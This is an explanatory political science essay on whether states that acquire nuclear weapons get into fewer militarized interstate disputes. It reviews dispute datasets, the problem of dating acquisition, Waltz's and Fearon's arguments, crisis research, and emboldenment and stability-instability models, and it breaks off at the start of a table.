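# Does acquiring nuclear weapons reduce militarized disputes?

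## How acquisition and militarized disputes are counted

Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons that they could deliver to a target: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme and 17 that launched one. Political scientists disagree about whether acquiring nuclear weapons led the ten to have fewer armed confrontations with other states, more, or about as many.

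The answer bears on preventive war, an attack to stop a rival's weapons programme before it succeeds. A post on the political science site Good Authority set out the disagreement when there was much talk of such an attack on Iran. Matthew Kroenig, who advocated attacking, expected Iran to become much more aggressive once it had the bomb. Kenneth Waltz, a "proliferation optimist", held that people keep predicting terrible behaviour from newly armed adversaries and that, if anything, the opposite keeps happening. The post's example is China, whose foreign policy arguably became less disruptive after it got the bomb, though the United States and the Soviet Union had both contemplated striking Mao's programme. (Israel and the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.) The answer also affects how far a government should go, through security guarantees and export controls, to keep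 others from going nuclear. A count of disputes alone can't settle either decision. The post opposed both an attack on Iran and an Iranian bomb, the bomb mainly because other states in the region might follow and because someone might lose control of the weapons.

### Deterrence and second strike

Deterrence is the main reason to expect fewer disputes. A state deters an adversary by threatening enough damage that the adversary prefers to leave things alone. Roughly, the threat works if *g* < *p* × *c*, where *g* is what the adversary hopes to gain, *c* is the damage threatened, and *p* is the adversary's estimate of the chance that the state would carry out the threat. Nuclear weapons make *c* enormous, so even a small *p* may be enough. They raise *p* much less, because it depends on how much the threatening state cares about the issue. The Israeli politician Ehud Barak worried that Iran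 would threaten a nuclear attack if Israel struck Hezbollah or Hamas in response to rocket fire, but according to the Good Authority post, such a threat would not be credible.

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate. States usually rely on submarines at sea and mobile missiles for this. If a state lacks that capability, a rival may hope to destroy its whole arsenal in a first strike, and fear of this gives the state a reason to fire early. Trager (2024) models this formally in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, where each side's incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. The acquisition dates below mark only when a state got its first bomb, which doesn't by itself provide a second-strike capability.

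### What counts as a dispute

Most of the statistical work draws on data from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to catalogue wars and lesser conflicts since 1816. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) wrote the project's standard definition of a militarized interstate dispute (MID), which is a linked set of events in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force explicitly directed at another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, specify that the act must be deliberate, overt and directed by a government, so the data exclude covert sabotage, however damaging.

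Coders give each state in a dispute a hostility level from 1 to 5, based on its most serious action. The actions in the table come from *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller 2023), which describes a rival dataset that keeps the original scheme.

| Level | Actions it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. No militarized action | The state is a party but makes no militarized move |
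| 2. Threat | To use force, blockade, occupy territory or declare war, among others |
| 3. Display | Show of force, alert, nuclear alert, mobilization, border fortification, border violation |
| 4. Use of force | Blockade, occupation, seizure, attack, clash, declaration of war, use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| 5. War | Battle in a war |

Gibler and Miller warn against reading the scores as steps of increasing severity. A nuclear alert and a border violation both score 3, and a declaration of war scores 4 even if nobody fires a shot.

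The 1996 definition refers to force "short of war", yet the dataset includes wars as its top level, level 5. The usual threshold for war is 1,000 battle deaths. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* page explains that a dispute can reach level 5 even if no single incident in it did, because repeated uses of force can add up to a war. A separate fatality scale sorts military deaths into seven categories: none, 1–25, 26–100, 101–250, 251–500, 501–999, and 1,000 or more. Gibler and Miller replace this scale with a minimum and a maximum estimate, because when a fight killed somewhere between 20 and 30 soldiers, the range straddled the cutoff at 25 and the project's coders had to enter the deaths as missing.

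Incidents belong to the same dispute if they share participants, location and at least one issue, and occur no more than six months apart. For example, Maoz and colleagues code the hostility between Germany and the United States from 1916 to 1918, including the war, as one dispute. It starts in February 1916, when Germany threatened to declare war. The threat is level 2 and makes Germany the initiator and the United States the target. German submarines then attacked American ships. Attacks are level 4, and because these continued the same quarrel, they raise the existing dispute's score for 1916 to 4 instead of opening a new dispute. The score rises to 5 for 1917 and 1918, but Maoz and colleagues start the war itself on 26 June 1917, when the first American force arrived in France, because they date wars from sustained combat and a declaration alone doesn't qualify. American battle deaths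 far exceeded 1,000, which puts the dispute in the top fatality category.

The six-month rule has a large effect on any count. Gibler and Miller's data contain a single confrontation between Israel and Lebanon from 1993 to 2014. It would count once in a study of how many disputes began, but 22 times in a study of how many years had a dispute under way.

### Coverage and corrections

Version 5.0 of the Correlates of War Project data covers 1816 to 2014. It therefore excludes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025, and includes at most nine calendar years of data on North Korea after its first nuclear test. The project has systematically coded individual incidents only from 1993. For earlier disputes with several participants, an analyst must either research who confronted whom or assume that everyone on one side confronted everyone on the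 other.

Douglas Gibler and Steven Miller spent about a decade rechecking these files and were scathing about them. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Miller reports changes to more than 72 per cent of the original data. He and his co-authors would remove 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent, for failing the project's own criteria, including 19 for which they found no source. Gibler and Miller's later codebook reports at least 2,588 errors in the dispute-level data and at least 5,913 in the participant-level data. Some corrections remove double counting, such as the listing of Germany and Belgium in 1939–40 both as a separate dispute and as part of the Second World War. Others remove events that Gibler and Miller think never belonged, such as border closures entered as blockades. They also set apart cases in which a state acted against private citizens and the event counts only because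 the citizens' government protested. According to the University of Alabama's *Data User Agreement* page, which offers their datasets for download, these cases do meet the project's definition of a dispute.

That concession affects how to read the error counts, because part of the disagreement is over interpretation. Many of the 72 per cent are minor changes. Still, Gibler and Miller would trust the original data as a cross-check only for 2002 to 2014. Nine of the ten nuclear acquisitions happened before 2002, so any comparison of disputes before and after acquisition rests mostly on data from before that period.

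### When a state became nuclear

The obvious marker of acquisition is a state's first nuclear test. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* dates acquisition this way for eight states. The test year is largely uncontroversial for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, but it works poorly for the other five nuclear states. Israel has never acknowledged a test, and South Africa built and dismantled an arsenal without testing.

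Many datasets therefore use some definition of a usable weapon. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) requires a nuclear explosive that the state can deliver, tested or not. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never qualified by that standard because they had no operational control over the Soviet weapons left on their soil. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, ask whether a state had the components ready to assemble, so they date India to 1988, when it had components ready for "quick assembly", rather than to its 1974 explosion. They date Pakistan to 1987 on weaker evidence, because the engineer A. Q. Khan strongly hinted that year that his country had the capability. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, use 1990 instead.

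Israel's acquisition date varies by a few years depending on which stage is counted. Jo and Gartzke code 1966 under their components rule, but write in their summary that Israel probably assembled its first device in 1967, the year Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* also gives. South Africa's two dates probably correspond to a device from 1979 that was never deployed and a bomb from 1982, both of which appear in Johnston's Archive's privately kept list, *Nuclear warheads and applications*.

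According to Hymans (2023), American intelligence analysts changed how they judged whether North Korea had nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, they asked whether the country would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s, they had lost confidence in testing as a sign, and they credited North Korea with weapons because it had allegedly accumulated a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. The CIA told Congress in 2002 that the country had one weapon and possibly two, although North Korea did not conduct its first test until 2006.

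| State | First test | Other dates in use, and what they mark |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | – |
| Britain | 1952 | – |
| France | 1960 | – |
| China | 1964 | – |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 1966, components ready (Jo and Gartzke); 1967, first device (Bunk); 1969, deployment (Avner Cohen, cited by Jo and Gartzke) |
| India | 1974 | 1988, components ready (Jo and Gartzke) |
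| South Africa | None acknowledged | 1979, first weapon (Jo and Gartzke); 1982, start of the nuclear years in Good Authority; no weapons left by July 1991 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1987, Khan's hint (Jo and Gartzke); 1990 (Bailo and Goldsmith) |
| North Korea | 2006 | Early 1990s, plutonium estimate (Hymans) |

These discrepancies are substantial for a sample of ten. Jo and Gartzke count both India and Pakistan as nuclear from 1988, which gives 27 years of data through 2014. Starting from Pakistan's first test instead gives 17 years and moves ten years of a very hostile relationship from after acquisition to before it. South Africa had its weapons so briefly that three years' difference in dating is a large share of its time as a nuclear state.

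### Being in a dispute, starting one, being the target of one

"More conflict" can mean that a state is in more disputes overall, that it starts more of them, or that other states start more of them against it. If every dispute has only two parties, the number a state is in equals the number it starts plus the number started against it.

The total number of disputes can therefore fall while one of its parts rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state starts four disputes and is the target in six during the ten years before it acquires the bomb, then starts six and is the target in two during the ten years afterwards. Its total falls from ten to eight, which looks like pacification, but the state is starting more disputes, and its neighbours are challenging it less often because they are afraid. Deterrence and emboldenment (the claim that a state uses or threatens force more readily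 because it has nuclear weapons) would both be true of this state, but the total would show only the net result.

A state's risk of attack seems to grow as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon, because rivals see that they have little time left to act, according to research for the Rising Powers Initiative. The risk drops sharply once the state has the bomb, but not below the risk for states that never sought one.

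Counting minor and severe disputes together can also hide differences between them. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller report that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons are more prone to low-level conflict but no more prone to war.

Which state counts as the initiator can depend on how a dispute is split into pairs of states. The project's participant file for the 1990–91 Gulf War lists Iraq on the initiating side, because it invaded Kuwait, and the United States, Britain and France among those on the other. Software that splits this file into pairs makes Iraq the initiator against every one of them. Maoz and colleagues code the pairs by hand and find that Iraq started the dispute with Kuwait, but the United States started the one with Iraq when it sent forces to the Saudi–Iraqi border. The software would also record Jordan as an initiator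 against the whole coalition, although Jordan took no militarized action and received threats from three nuclear powers. "Initiator" here means only the state that made the first militarized move within the pair, which may well be a move in another state's defence.

Some disputes open with a firefight in which nobody can tell who shot first. According to *The Militarized Interstate Participant (MIP) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller 2023), the data then place the state with the lower country number on side A, normally the initiator's side. India's number is 750 and Pakistan's is 770, so an analyst who treats side A as the initiator would count India as starting every such clash along the Kashmir line. The United States is number 2, so it would count as the initiator of any such clash with another state.

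### The two comparisons

One way to measure the effect of nuclear weapons is to compare a state's yearly rate of disputes with and without them. The Good Authority post does this for the nine states that went nuclear between 1945 and 2001, first for all disputes and then for those the state initiated. The United States can't be compared this way because it had the bomb from 1945 and the sample includes no earlier years. The method is useful because some things about a state stay the same. China's geography and old quarrels, for example, were the same before and after it acquired the bomb in 1964, though much else about its situation may have changed.

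The alternative is to compare nuclear-armed states with non-nuclear ones over the same period, usually pair by pair. Bailo and Goldsmith report raw averages for 1954 to 2010 on a conflict scale whose highest recorded value is 7. Pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01, pairs with one nuclear state 0.04, and pairs with two 0.25. Average conflict is much higher in pairs with nuclear weapons, but the pairs also differ in how much they have to fight about. The 13,813 non-nuclear pairs include many like Tanzania and Turkey, which have almost nothing to fight about, and the 44 pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons include India and Pakistan.

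The Good Authority post reports a regression that combines country and year fixed effects. It compares each state with its own average and removes whatever raised or lowered disputes for all states in a given year.

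## The case that disputes fall

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) makes the best-known argument that disputes should fall. He held that nobody can be sure a war against a nuclear power will stay small, and that this uncertainty makes everyone involved more careful, including the state with the bomb. If he is right, a new nuclear state should start fewer disputes and face fewer.

### Waltz's argument

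Waltz argues that without nuclear weapons, a decent chance of winning is reason enough to fight, because leaders can survive a defeat that comes late and does limited damage. His examples are Britain and France, which stumbled into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory, and Germany and France in 1914, which both hoped to win although they thought their forces evenly matched. A state that attacks a nuclear power can't know whether its target will retaliate, but if the target does, the attacker may lose several cities at once, even if it has been winning battles. Waltz concludes that a state can sensibly attack a nuclear power only if it is certain of success.

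Under the deterrence condition given earlier, a state attacks only if the gain exceeds the probability of a nuclear response multiplied by the loss it would cause (*g* > *p* × *c*). The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The first row describes a case without nuclear weapons, so *p* is the chance of defeat and *c* is the cost of defeat. The other two rows leave out the ordinary costs of fighting.

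| Prize | Defender's forces | Gain (*g*) | Possible loss (*c*) | Chance of that loss (*p*) | *p* × *c* | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A province | Conventional | 100 | 150 | 40% | 60 | Yes |
| A province | Nuclear | 100 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | No |
| An empty strip of border | Nuclear | 1 | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | Yes |

The conventional defender can't deter the attack even with a 40 per cent chance of winning, while the nuclear defender deters it with a 5 per cent chance of retaliating, and anything above 1 per cent would be enough. The estimates can be badly wrong without changing this result. If the loss were only 5,000, *p* × *c* would be 250, still well above the gain. Waltz makes the same point when he argues that a government wondering whether it would lose two cities or ten stops looking for risks worth taking. He thinks this removes a major cause of war, since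 conventional wars often begin because one side misjudges the other's strength.

The border strip is worth a hundredth as much as the province, but a nuclear response is 5,000 times less likely, because hardly anyone would believe that a government would start a nuclear war over it. Deterrence therefore fails here, as it does for minor stakes whenever *p* shrinks faster than *g*. Waltz accepted that this often happens. Where little is at stake, he wrote, "the deterrent does not deter". He made a similar exception for disputed territory, and expected Israel to need conventional forces as long as it held the West Bank and Gaza.

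Waltz's argument is about wars and serious attacks on a state's own territory. Counts of militarized disputes also include border violations and shows of force, many of them over small stakes. Waltz could therefore be right about war even if the number of disputes stayed flat after a state acquired nuclear weapons, while a drop would mean the weapons were preventing more kinds of conflict than his argument requires.

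The new nuclear state's own reasons for becoming more careful are less obvious. If its target has no bomb and no nuclear ally, *p* is zero and the inequality gives no reason for restraint. Waltz offers other reasons. A state that can deter invasion no longer needs extra territory as a buffer, so it has one less motive for conquest. It also attracts suspicion. Waltz suggests that a nuclear Libya would have to watch even its rhetoric, because someone might blame it for an anonymous attack and strike back. Finally, a state that used nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear neighbour couldn't predict how the other nuclear powers would react. That last reason discourages a government from using the bomb, but it does much less to discourage conventional disputes with a neighbour that is now afraid to hit back hard. People who expect nuclear weapons to embolden states begin their argument with such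 disputes.

Critics have also said that Waltz relies on leaders being rational. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his later book-length debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, complains of "rationalist fallacies". Waltz had already answered this in 1981. Leaders don't have to calculate well, he argued, so long as they are averse to catastrophe, and even rulers whom outsiders called irrational have been. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya let other Arab leaders mediate after his forces and Egypt's exchanged raids in 1977. (Neither man faced a nuclear threat, so these cases are evidence that such rulers respond to danger in general.)

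Waltz favoured a slow spread of nuclear weapons, which would give states time to learn to live with them. He didn't want governments to hand them out, but he thought the United States was wrong to work so hard to prevent any spread at all. He was no less positive about the weapons nine years later, when he called them "a tremendous force for peace" in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (Waltz 1990).

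### Nine states before and after

The before-and-after comparison on Good Authority tests the prediction directly. The political scientist James Fearon wrote it in January 2012 for the Monkey Cage, a political science blog, after failing to find a simple country-by-country comparison in the existing research. Vento Sueste's *Guerra, paz e armas nucleares* (2012), which reprinted part of it, and Opinio Juris' *What if Nuclear Proliferation Reduces the Incidence of War?* (2012) both attribute it to him.

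He used Zeev Maoz's version of the Correlates of War data for 1945 to 2001 to compare eight countries, leaving out the United States for lack of earlier data. The yearly rate of disputes fell after acquisition for China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain, in several cases by a lot. It was higher in the nuclear years for the Soviet Union and South Africa.

Good Authority also counted the disputes that each state started, using the "primary initiator" variable in Maoz's data. These fell for the same six states and not for the other two, though the pattern was perhaps a little weaker. This count matters more for the argument with people like Kroenig, because a state's total can fall even while nuclear weapons embolden it to start more disputes, though that didn't happen in any of the six.

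Six out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the bomb made no difference and each state's rate was as likely to rise as to fall, like a coin toss, six or more falls would occur in 37 out of 256 equally likely outcomes, or about 14 per cent of the time. Counting six or more rises as well doubles the figure to 29 per cent. Fearon warns that the Soviet baseline covers only four years, 1945 to 1948, just as the Cold War was starting. Dropping the Soviet Union leaves six falls in seven, and six or more would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

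The sign test ignores the size of the changes, which wastes information, since Fearon describes some of the declines as big. But it also treats the states as independent when they aren't. Many of Pakistan's disputes are with India, so a calmer period between the two would lower both countries' rates.

Fearon's regression uses the size of the changes. In outline, it is:

*disputes* = *state's average* + *year effect* + *b* × *nuclear* + *k* × *GDP* + *error*

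Here *nuclear* is 1 in years when the state has the bomb and 0 in other years, and *b* is the effect being estimated. Suppose a state averaged 3 disputes a year before it acquired the bomb and 2.3 afterwards, while the average for other states fell by 0.2 over the same period. Leaving GDP aside, the regression would attribute 0.2 of the drop to the general trend and 0.5 to the bomb. The equation includes GDP as a rough measure of military capability. Powerful states tend to get into more disputes, so economic growth after a state got the bomb could hide part of a decline.

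Fearon's estimate of *b* is about minus one half, meaning that a state has, on average, one dispute fewer every two years when it has nuclear weapons. He describes the result as close to statistically significant at *p* = .10. (This *p* is not the *p* in the deterrence inequality.) If nuclear weapons had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up roughly one time in ten, and the usual threshold in journals is one in twenty. He clustered the errors by country, which allows one state's years to resemble each other instead of treating each year as independent evidence. This is the right method, but it tends to understate uncertainty when few states change status, and here only eight do.

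He "wouldn't put a lot of weight on" the regression, and concluded only that the pattern in the raw rates survives the controls and perhaps becomes a bit stronger. He also wrote that other states' failure to become much more aggressive doesn't mean that Iran won't. He would have been worried if Iran had a long and deeply held claim to a neighbour's territory, which he didn't think it had, because the bomb can protect a conquest. If Saddam Hussein had had nuclear weapons in 1990, for example, getting Iraq out of Kuwait would have been much harder, or impossible.

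The Dish's *Would A Nuclear Iran Start More Wars?* (2012) summarized Fearon as finding that nations typically become less aggressive once they have the bomb. Fearon himself wrote that they generally didn't get much more aggressive, which is a safer conclusion to draw from eight cases.

 

The "before" years are a bigger problem than the small sample. Rivals are more likely to attack a state as it nears the bomb, a pattern that *Conventional Wisdom?*, a study of armed conflict from 1945 to 2001, also reports. The years just before acquisition may therefore be unusually violent, and if a state merely returned to normal afterwards, Fearon's comparison would make it look as if nuclear weapons had reduced its disputes.

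Fixed effects don't remove this or other changes specific to one state. In the decades when they became nuclear powers, Britain and France also gave up most of their empires, which left them with fewer places to get into disputes.

Fearon's dispute data also wouldn't include attacks by proxies. In a comment under the Opinio Juris post, the law professor Eugene Kontorovich argued that people should worry about a fall in wars, because a nuclear power that nobody dares to fight can safely do other harm, such as disrupting oil shipping or backing attacks by Hezbollah and Hamas. This is a fair objection to reading the decline as good behaviour, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that disputes between governments became less frequent. That finding has some later support. Suh's *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* also reports that nuclear states are involved in fewer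 disputes than non-nuclear ones.

### Violence in crises

In *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley (2007) studied what happens once a confrontation has become serious. They contrasted the optimists' claim that nuclear weapons raise the stakes too high for war with the pessimists' reply that new nuclear states may not behave rationally. According to the prize jury's summary published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), they found that crises involving nuclear states more often end without violence, and that war becomes even less likely as the number of nuclear states involved rises.

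States choose which crises to enter, so crises with a nuclear participant might differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) adjusted for two such selection effects across all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states still held back from violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States with weapons programmes had more crises, which is another reason to suspect that Fearon's "before" years were abnormally tense.

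This fits Waltz's logic better than a general decline in disputes would. At the start of a crisis the chance of nuclear use is tiny, so governments still enter crises. As the fighting threatens to grow, that chance rises and they back away. So the evidence that the bomb restrains governments during a crisis is better than the evidence that it prevents confrontations.

In *Winning with the Bomb*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) also report that nuclear states are more likely to prevail against non-nuclear opponents, and that these crises are much shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states. This is less favorable to Waltz's argument because, although short crises leave less time for bloodshed, they also make starting one more attractive to the side that expects to win.

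### China after 1964

China is the optimists' favourite example. In its first fifteen years the People's Republic fought the United States in Korea, shelled islands held by Taiwan in two crises and went to war with India. It tested its first bomb in October 1964, and its rate of disputes was lower afterwards. The American Conservative's *Proliferation Has Moderating Effects (II)* quotes Waltz as saying that the Soviet Union and China both "behaved much more radically before they had nuclear weapons". Fearon's count supports this claim for China but contradicts it for the Soviet Union.

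Waltz thought that even a crude Chinese force could restrain the Soviet Union. An analyst writing in 1979 under the name Justin Galen estimated that China had 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, 60 to 80 intermediate-range missiles, and 80 obsolete bombers. He doubted that the missiles were reliable and believed that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that locating virtually all of them wasn't enough, because no political aim was worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk, Tomsk, and possibly Moscow.

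Much else changed in China, however. It reconciled with the United States in the early 1970s, Mao died in 1976, and his successors turned to economic growth. Any of these could have lowered the number of disputes. Waltz wrote that China's nuclear forces had neither prevented nor prompted the rapprochement with Washington, so by his account one of the main reasons for a quieter China had little to do with the bomb. And China still invaded Vietnam in 1979, fifteen years after its first nuclear test.

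The Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 is harder for the optimists to explain. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty men. A larger battle followed on 15 March. China had been a nuclear power for less than five years, and it had attacked a far stronger nuclear power. That summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck China's nuclear facilities. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October.

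Waltz can answer that his argument exempts minor stakes such as an empty island, and that both sides stopped well short of full-scale war. But the stakes grew, and within months the Chinese leadership feared a major Soviet attack and was leaving Beijing. A government that considers only the island's value when it decides to attack will underestimate *p*, because the probability of nuclear use can rise as the fight goes on.

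*Fear and Loathing When Nuclear Proliferation Emboldens*, a study of Mao and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, offers an explanation for both the clashes and the calm. It argues that leaders of new nuclear powers authorize dangerous coercive policies at first, because people judge risks by the examples that come easily to mind. After these leaders experience fear at the nuclear brink, they and their successors become more moderate. If that is right, a long-run average can hide a dangerous beginning. In another invented example, a state has 3 disputes a year before acquisition, 4 a year for the first five years after it, and 1.5 a year for the next 32. Its average as a nuclear power is about 1.8, so a comparison like Fearon's would show a large fall.

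## The case that disputes rise

People who expect nuclear weapons to cause more disputes mostly agree with Waltz that the weapons make large wars too dangerous. But they conclude that a government can push a rival harder in small conflicts if the rival is afraid to let them grow into a large war.

Writers often use "emboldenment" for three separate arguments. According to the shield argument, a nuclear state provokes an old rival because the rival is afraid to hit back hard. According to the wider-interests argument, it takes up quarrels it once had to leave alone, with new opponents. The stability-instability paradox mainly concerns pairs of nuclear states and predicts more small conflicts between them when nuclear war seems unlikely.

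### Shields and new quarrels

The political scientist S. Paul Kapur makes the best-known version of the shield argument. As Bell (2021) explains in *Nuclear Reactions*, Kapur expects aggression from states that are conventionally weak and want to change the status quo. Such a state normally can't risk attacking a stronger neighbour, because it would lose the war. Once the weak state has nuclear weapons, its neighbour has to worry that winning too decisively will provoke a nuclear response. The neighbour therefore limits its retaliation, and the weak state has less to lose by attacking. The usual example is Pakistan, whose troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil a year after its 1998 nuclear tests. Bell objects that Kapur's theory makes no explicit prediction for strong states or for states satisfied with the status quo.

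Suh points out that nuclear weapons shield an aggressor only if its rival believes it might use them, and a threat to use them to defend one's own territory is easier to believe than a threat to use them to defend a conquest. Suh allows for exceptions, such as a state with a very strong claim to the land it is attacking. Bell answers that the threat can work even if the rival doesn't believe the aggressor would deliberately choose to carry it out. He relies on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a state can make "threats that leave something to chance". Any fighting against a nuclear power carries some risk of escalating out of control, and that risk alone may persuade the rival to hold back.

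Nuclear weapons can also deter third parties from intervening. Bell argues, for instance, that South Africa's few bombs made Soviet intervention in Angola less likely. Nuclear weapons can shield an aggressor in this way even if its victim doesn't fear a nuclear attack, as long as the victim's potential helpers do.

The wider-interests argument depends more on resources. A state that can rely on nuclear weapons for its own defence may free up soldiers and money for elsewhere. After 1945, the United States demobilized most of its forces and still took on allies around the world. Bell thinks it could do this partly because the bomb made its promises believable without large armies. New allies also bring new enemies, so if this happens generally, the additional disputes should be with countries the nuclear state had not fought before. Bell cites statistical research that finds this pattern. The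 pattern could also be a selection effect, since a government with global ambitions is more likely both to want the bomb and to quarrel with distant countries.

A before-and-after total like Fearon's can't detect this change if the state gives up old quarrels as it takes on new ones.

### The stability-instability paradox

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, described the paradox in a 1965 essay. He thought nuclear weapons had added a balance of terror to the older balance of power between armies. If both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, so neither expects the other to start one in response to a limited attack, which makes limited attacks safer. Snyder recognized the opposing argument that a limited war might escalate by stages, and that fear of this would discourage anyone from starting one. He thought the paradox was probably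 the stronger effect, but that fear of escalation weakened it considerably.

Robert Jervis, a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, gave more weight to that fear. He argued in the 1980s that no government can be confident a war between nuclear powers will stay limited, because events can get out of control even if nobody wants them to. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) contrasts the expectation that nuclear weapons make states cautious at every level of conflict with the expectation that they make states cautious only about the most destructive wars. Some strategists wanted to increase the danger of escalation to deter conventional attacks. Trager notes that they avoided the word "destabilize" and spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a global nuclear one.

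How much caution to expect depends on how quickly the nuclear risk grows as a state uses more force. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models this relationship formally. Standard accounts of brinkmanship leave out the military balance almost entirely and treat a crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each side accepts more and more risk of disaster until one gives in. In Powell's model, a state also chooses how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of nuclear escalation.

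In a simplified example with invented numbers, a weak state is considering whether to seize a border province from a stronger neighbour. The province is worth 100 to the strong state and 300 to the weak one, and either would lose 10,000 in a nuclear exchange. A state's resolve is roughly the largest risk of a nuclear exchange it would accept to be certain of getting the province. That is 100/10,000, or 1 per cent, for the strong state and 3 per cent for the weak one.

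The last three columns of the table give the strong state's expected payoff from trying to retake the province. Each payoff is the chance of success times 100, minus the nuclear risk times 10,000. The calculation omits the strong state's ordinary costs of fighting to keep the arithmetic short.

| Force used | Chance of success | Nuclear risk | Payoff without nuclear weapons | Payoff with nuclear weapons | Payoff if the nuclear risk doubles |
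|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.05% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.3% | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Large | 90% | 1% | 90 | −10 | −110 |

Without nuclear weapons, the strong state uses its large force, so the weak state has a 10 per cent chance of keeping the province, which is worth 30 to it. If the weak state would lose 40 in casualties and sanctions by attacking, it doesn't attack.

With nuclear weapons, the strong state does best with a medium force. The weak state now has a 40 per cent chance of keeping the province. It values the province at 300, so that chance is worth 120. Subtracting 30 for the nuclear risk and 40 for the attack leaves a gain of 50, so it attacks. A weak state that valued the province at only 100 would lose 30 by attacking, so it would not attack. Nuclear weapons help the weak state in this example because it cares more about the province than its neighbour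 does.

If the nuclear risk at each level of force doubles, the strong state uses only a small force, and even the weak state that values the province at 100 now gains 20 by attacking. Fighting becomes more common but smaller in scale. Powell derives the general result that a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes conflict less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low levels. He also finds that a challenger uses less force when its opponent is more likely to be the more resolved side.

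Snyder argues that governments fight small wars because they feel safe from nuclear war, whereas Powell argues that they keep their wars small because they fear it. A rise in low-level disputes after both rivals acquire the bomb would fit either explanation.

The stronger side may also have better options than the table includes. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary by threatening a limited conventional success, if its forces can achieve it without crossing the escalation thresholds the state has set for itself. In the example, a small force with a 90 per cent chance of winning would restore deterrence, because the weak state would keep the province only 10 per cent of the time. Its expected gain of 30 would be less than the 40 it would lose by attacking.

 

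Powell assumes that more force always means more nuclear risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, makes the risk depend on how long the fighting lasts, since each additional day gives a false alarm, a misread map or a strike on a command post another chance to set off a nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies fight longest. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional fight, the chance that the conflict ends in a nuclear exchange is

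*n* / (*n* + *α* / [*w*(1 − *w*)])

Here *n* is the rate at which fighting sets off nuclear exchanges, and *α* sets how fast conventional fighting reaches a decision. With *α* = 0.1 and *n* = 0.001, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 0.25 per cent when the sides are even and 0.09 per cent when the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A defender that is ahead can therefore reduce the nuclear risk by sending more troops, which is impossible in Powell's model. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent such a large force to crush the Hungarian revolution of 1956, although a government might want to end a revolt quickly even if nuclear weapons did not exist.

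Schram's model predicts fewer wars as nuclear risk rises, as Waltz would expect. It can also predict more challenges. A defender is willing to fight only if its chance of winning is at least

1 − *αv* / (*c* + *nN*)

where *v* is the value of the prize, *c* the cost of fighting for one unit of time, and *N* the loss in a nuclear exchange. Suppose that *v* = 10, *c* = 2 and *N* = 1,000 for both sides, with *α* = 0.1 as before. Without nuclear risk (*n* = 0), the defender will fight if its chance of winning is at least 50 per cent, and the challenger will fight if the defender's chance is below 50 per cent. A defender with a 60 per cent chance therefore deters the challenge. If *n* rises to 0.001, the defender needs a 67 per cent chance before it will fight, while the challenger will fight only if the defender's chance is below 33 per cent. At 60 per cent, neither side is now willing to fight.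 The challenger knows this, so it takes the prize and the defender lets it go.

In this case, a dataset could record one more dispute but no additional war. Schram expects this outcome mainly when neither side values the prize very highly. When both value it highly, nuclear risk makes deterrence easier. The results apply only to two nuclear powers in a quarrel that threatens neither side's survival, and the model lets only the defender build up its forces.

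### Bell's six behaviours

Bell thinks "emboldenment" lumps together things governments do for different reasons. He distinguishes six ways nuclear weapons can change a state's foreign policy. The table gives his definitions and adds how each change would probably affect the number of disputes.

| Behaviour | Definition | Probable effect on the number of disputes |
|---|---|---|
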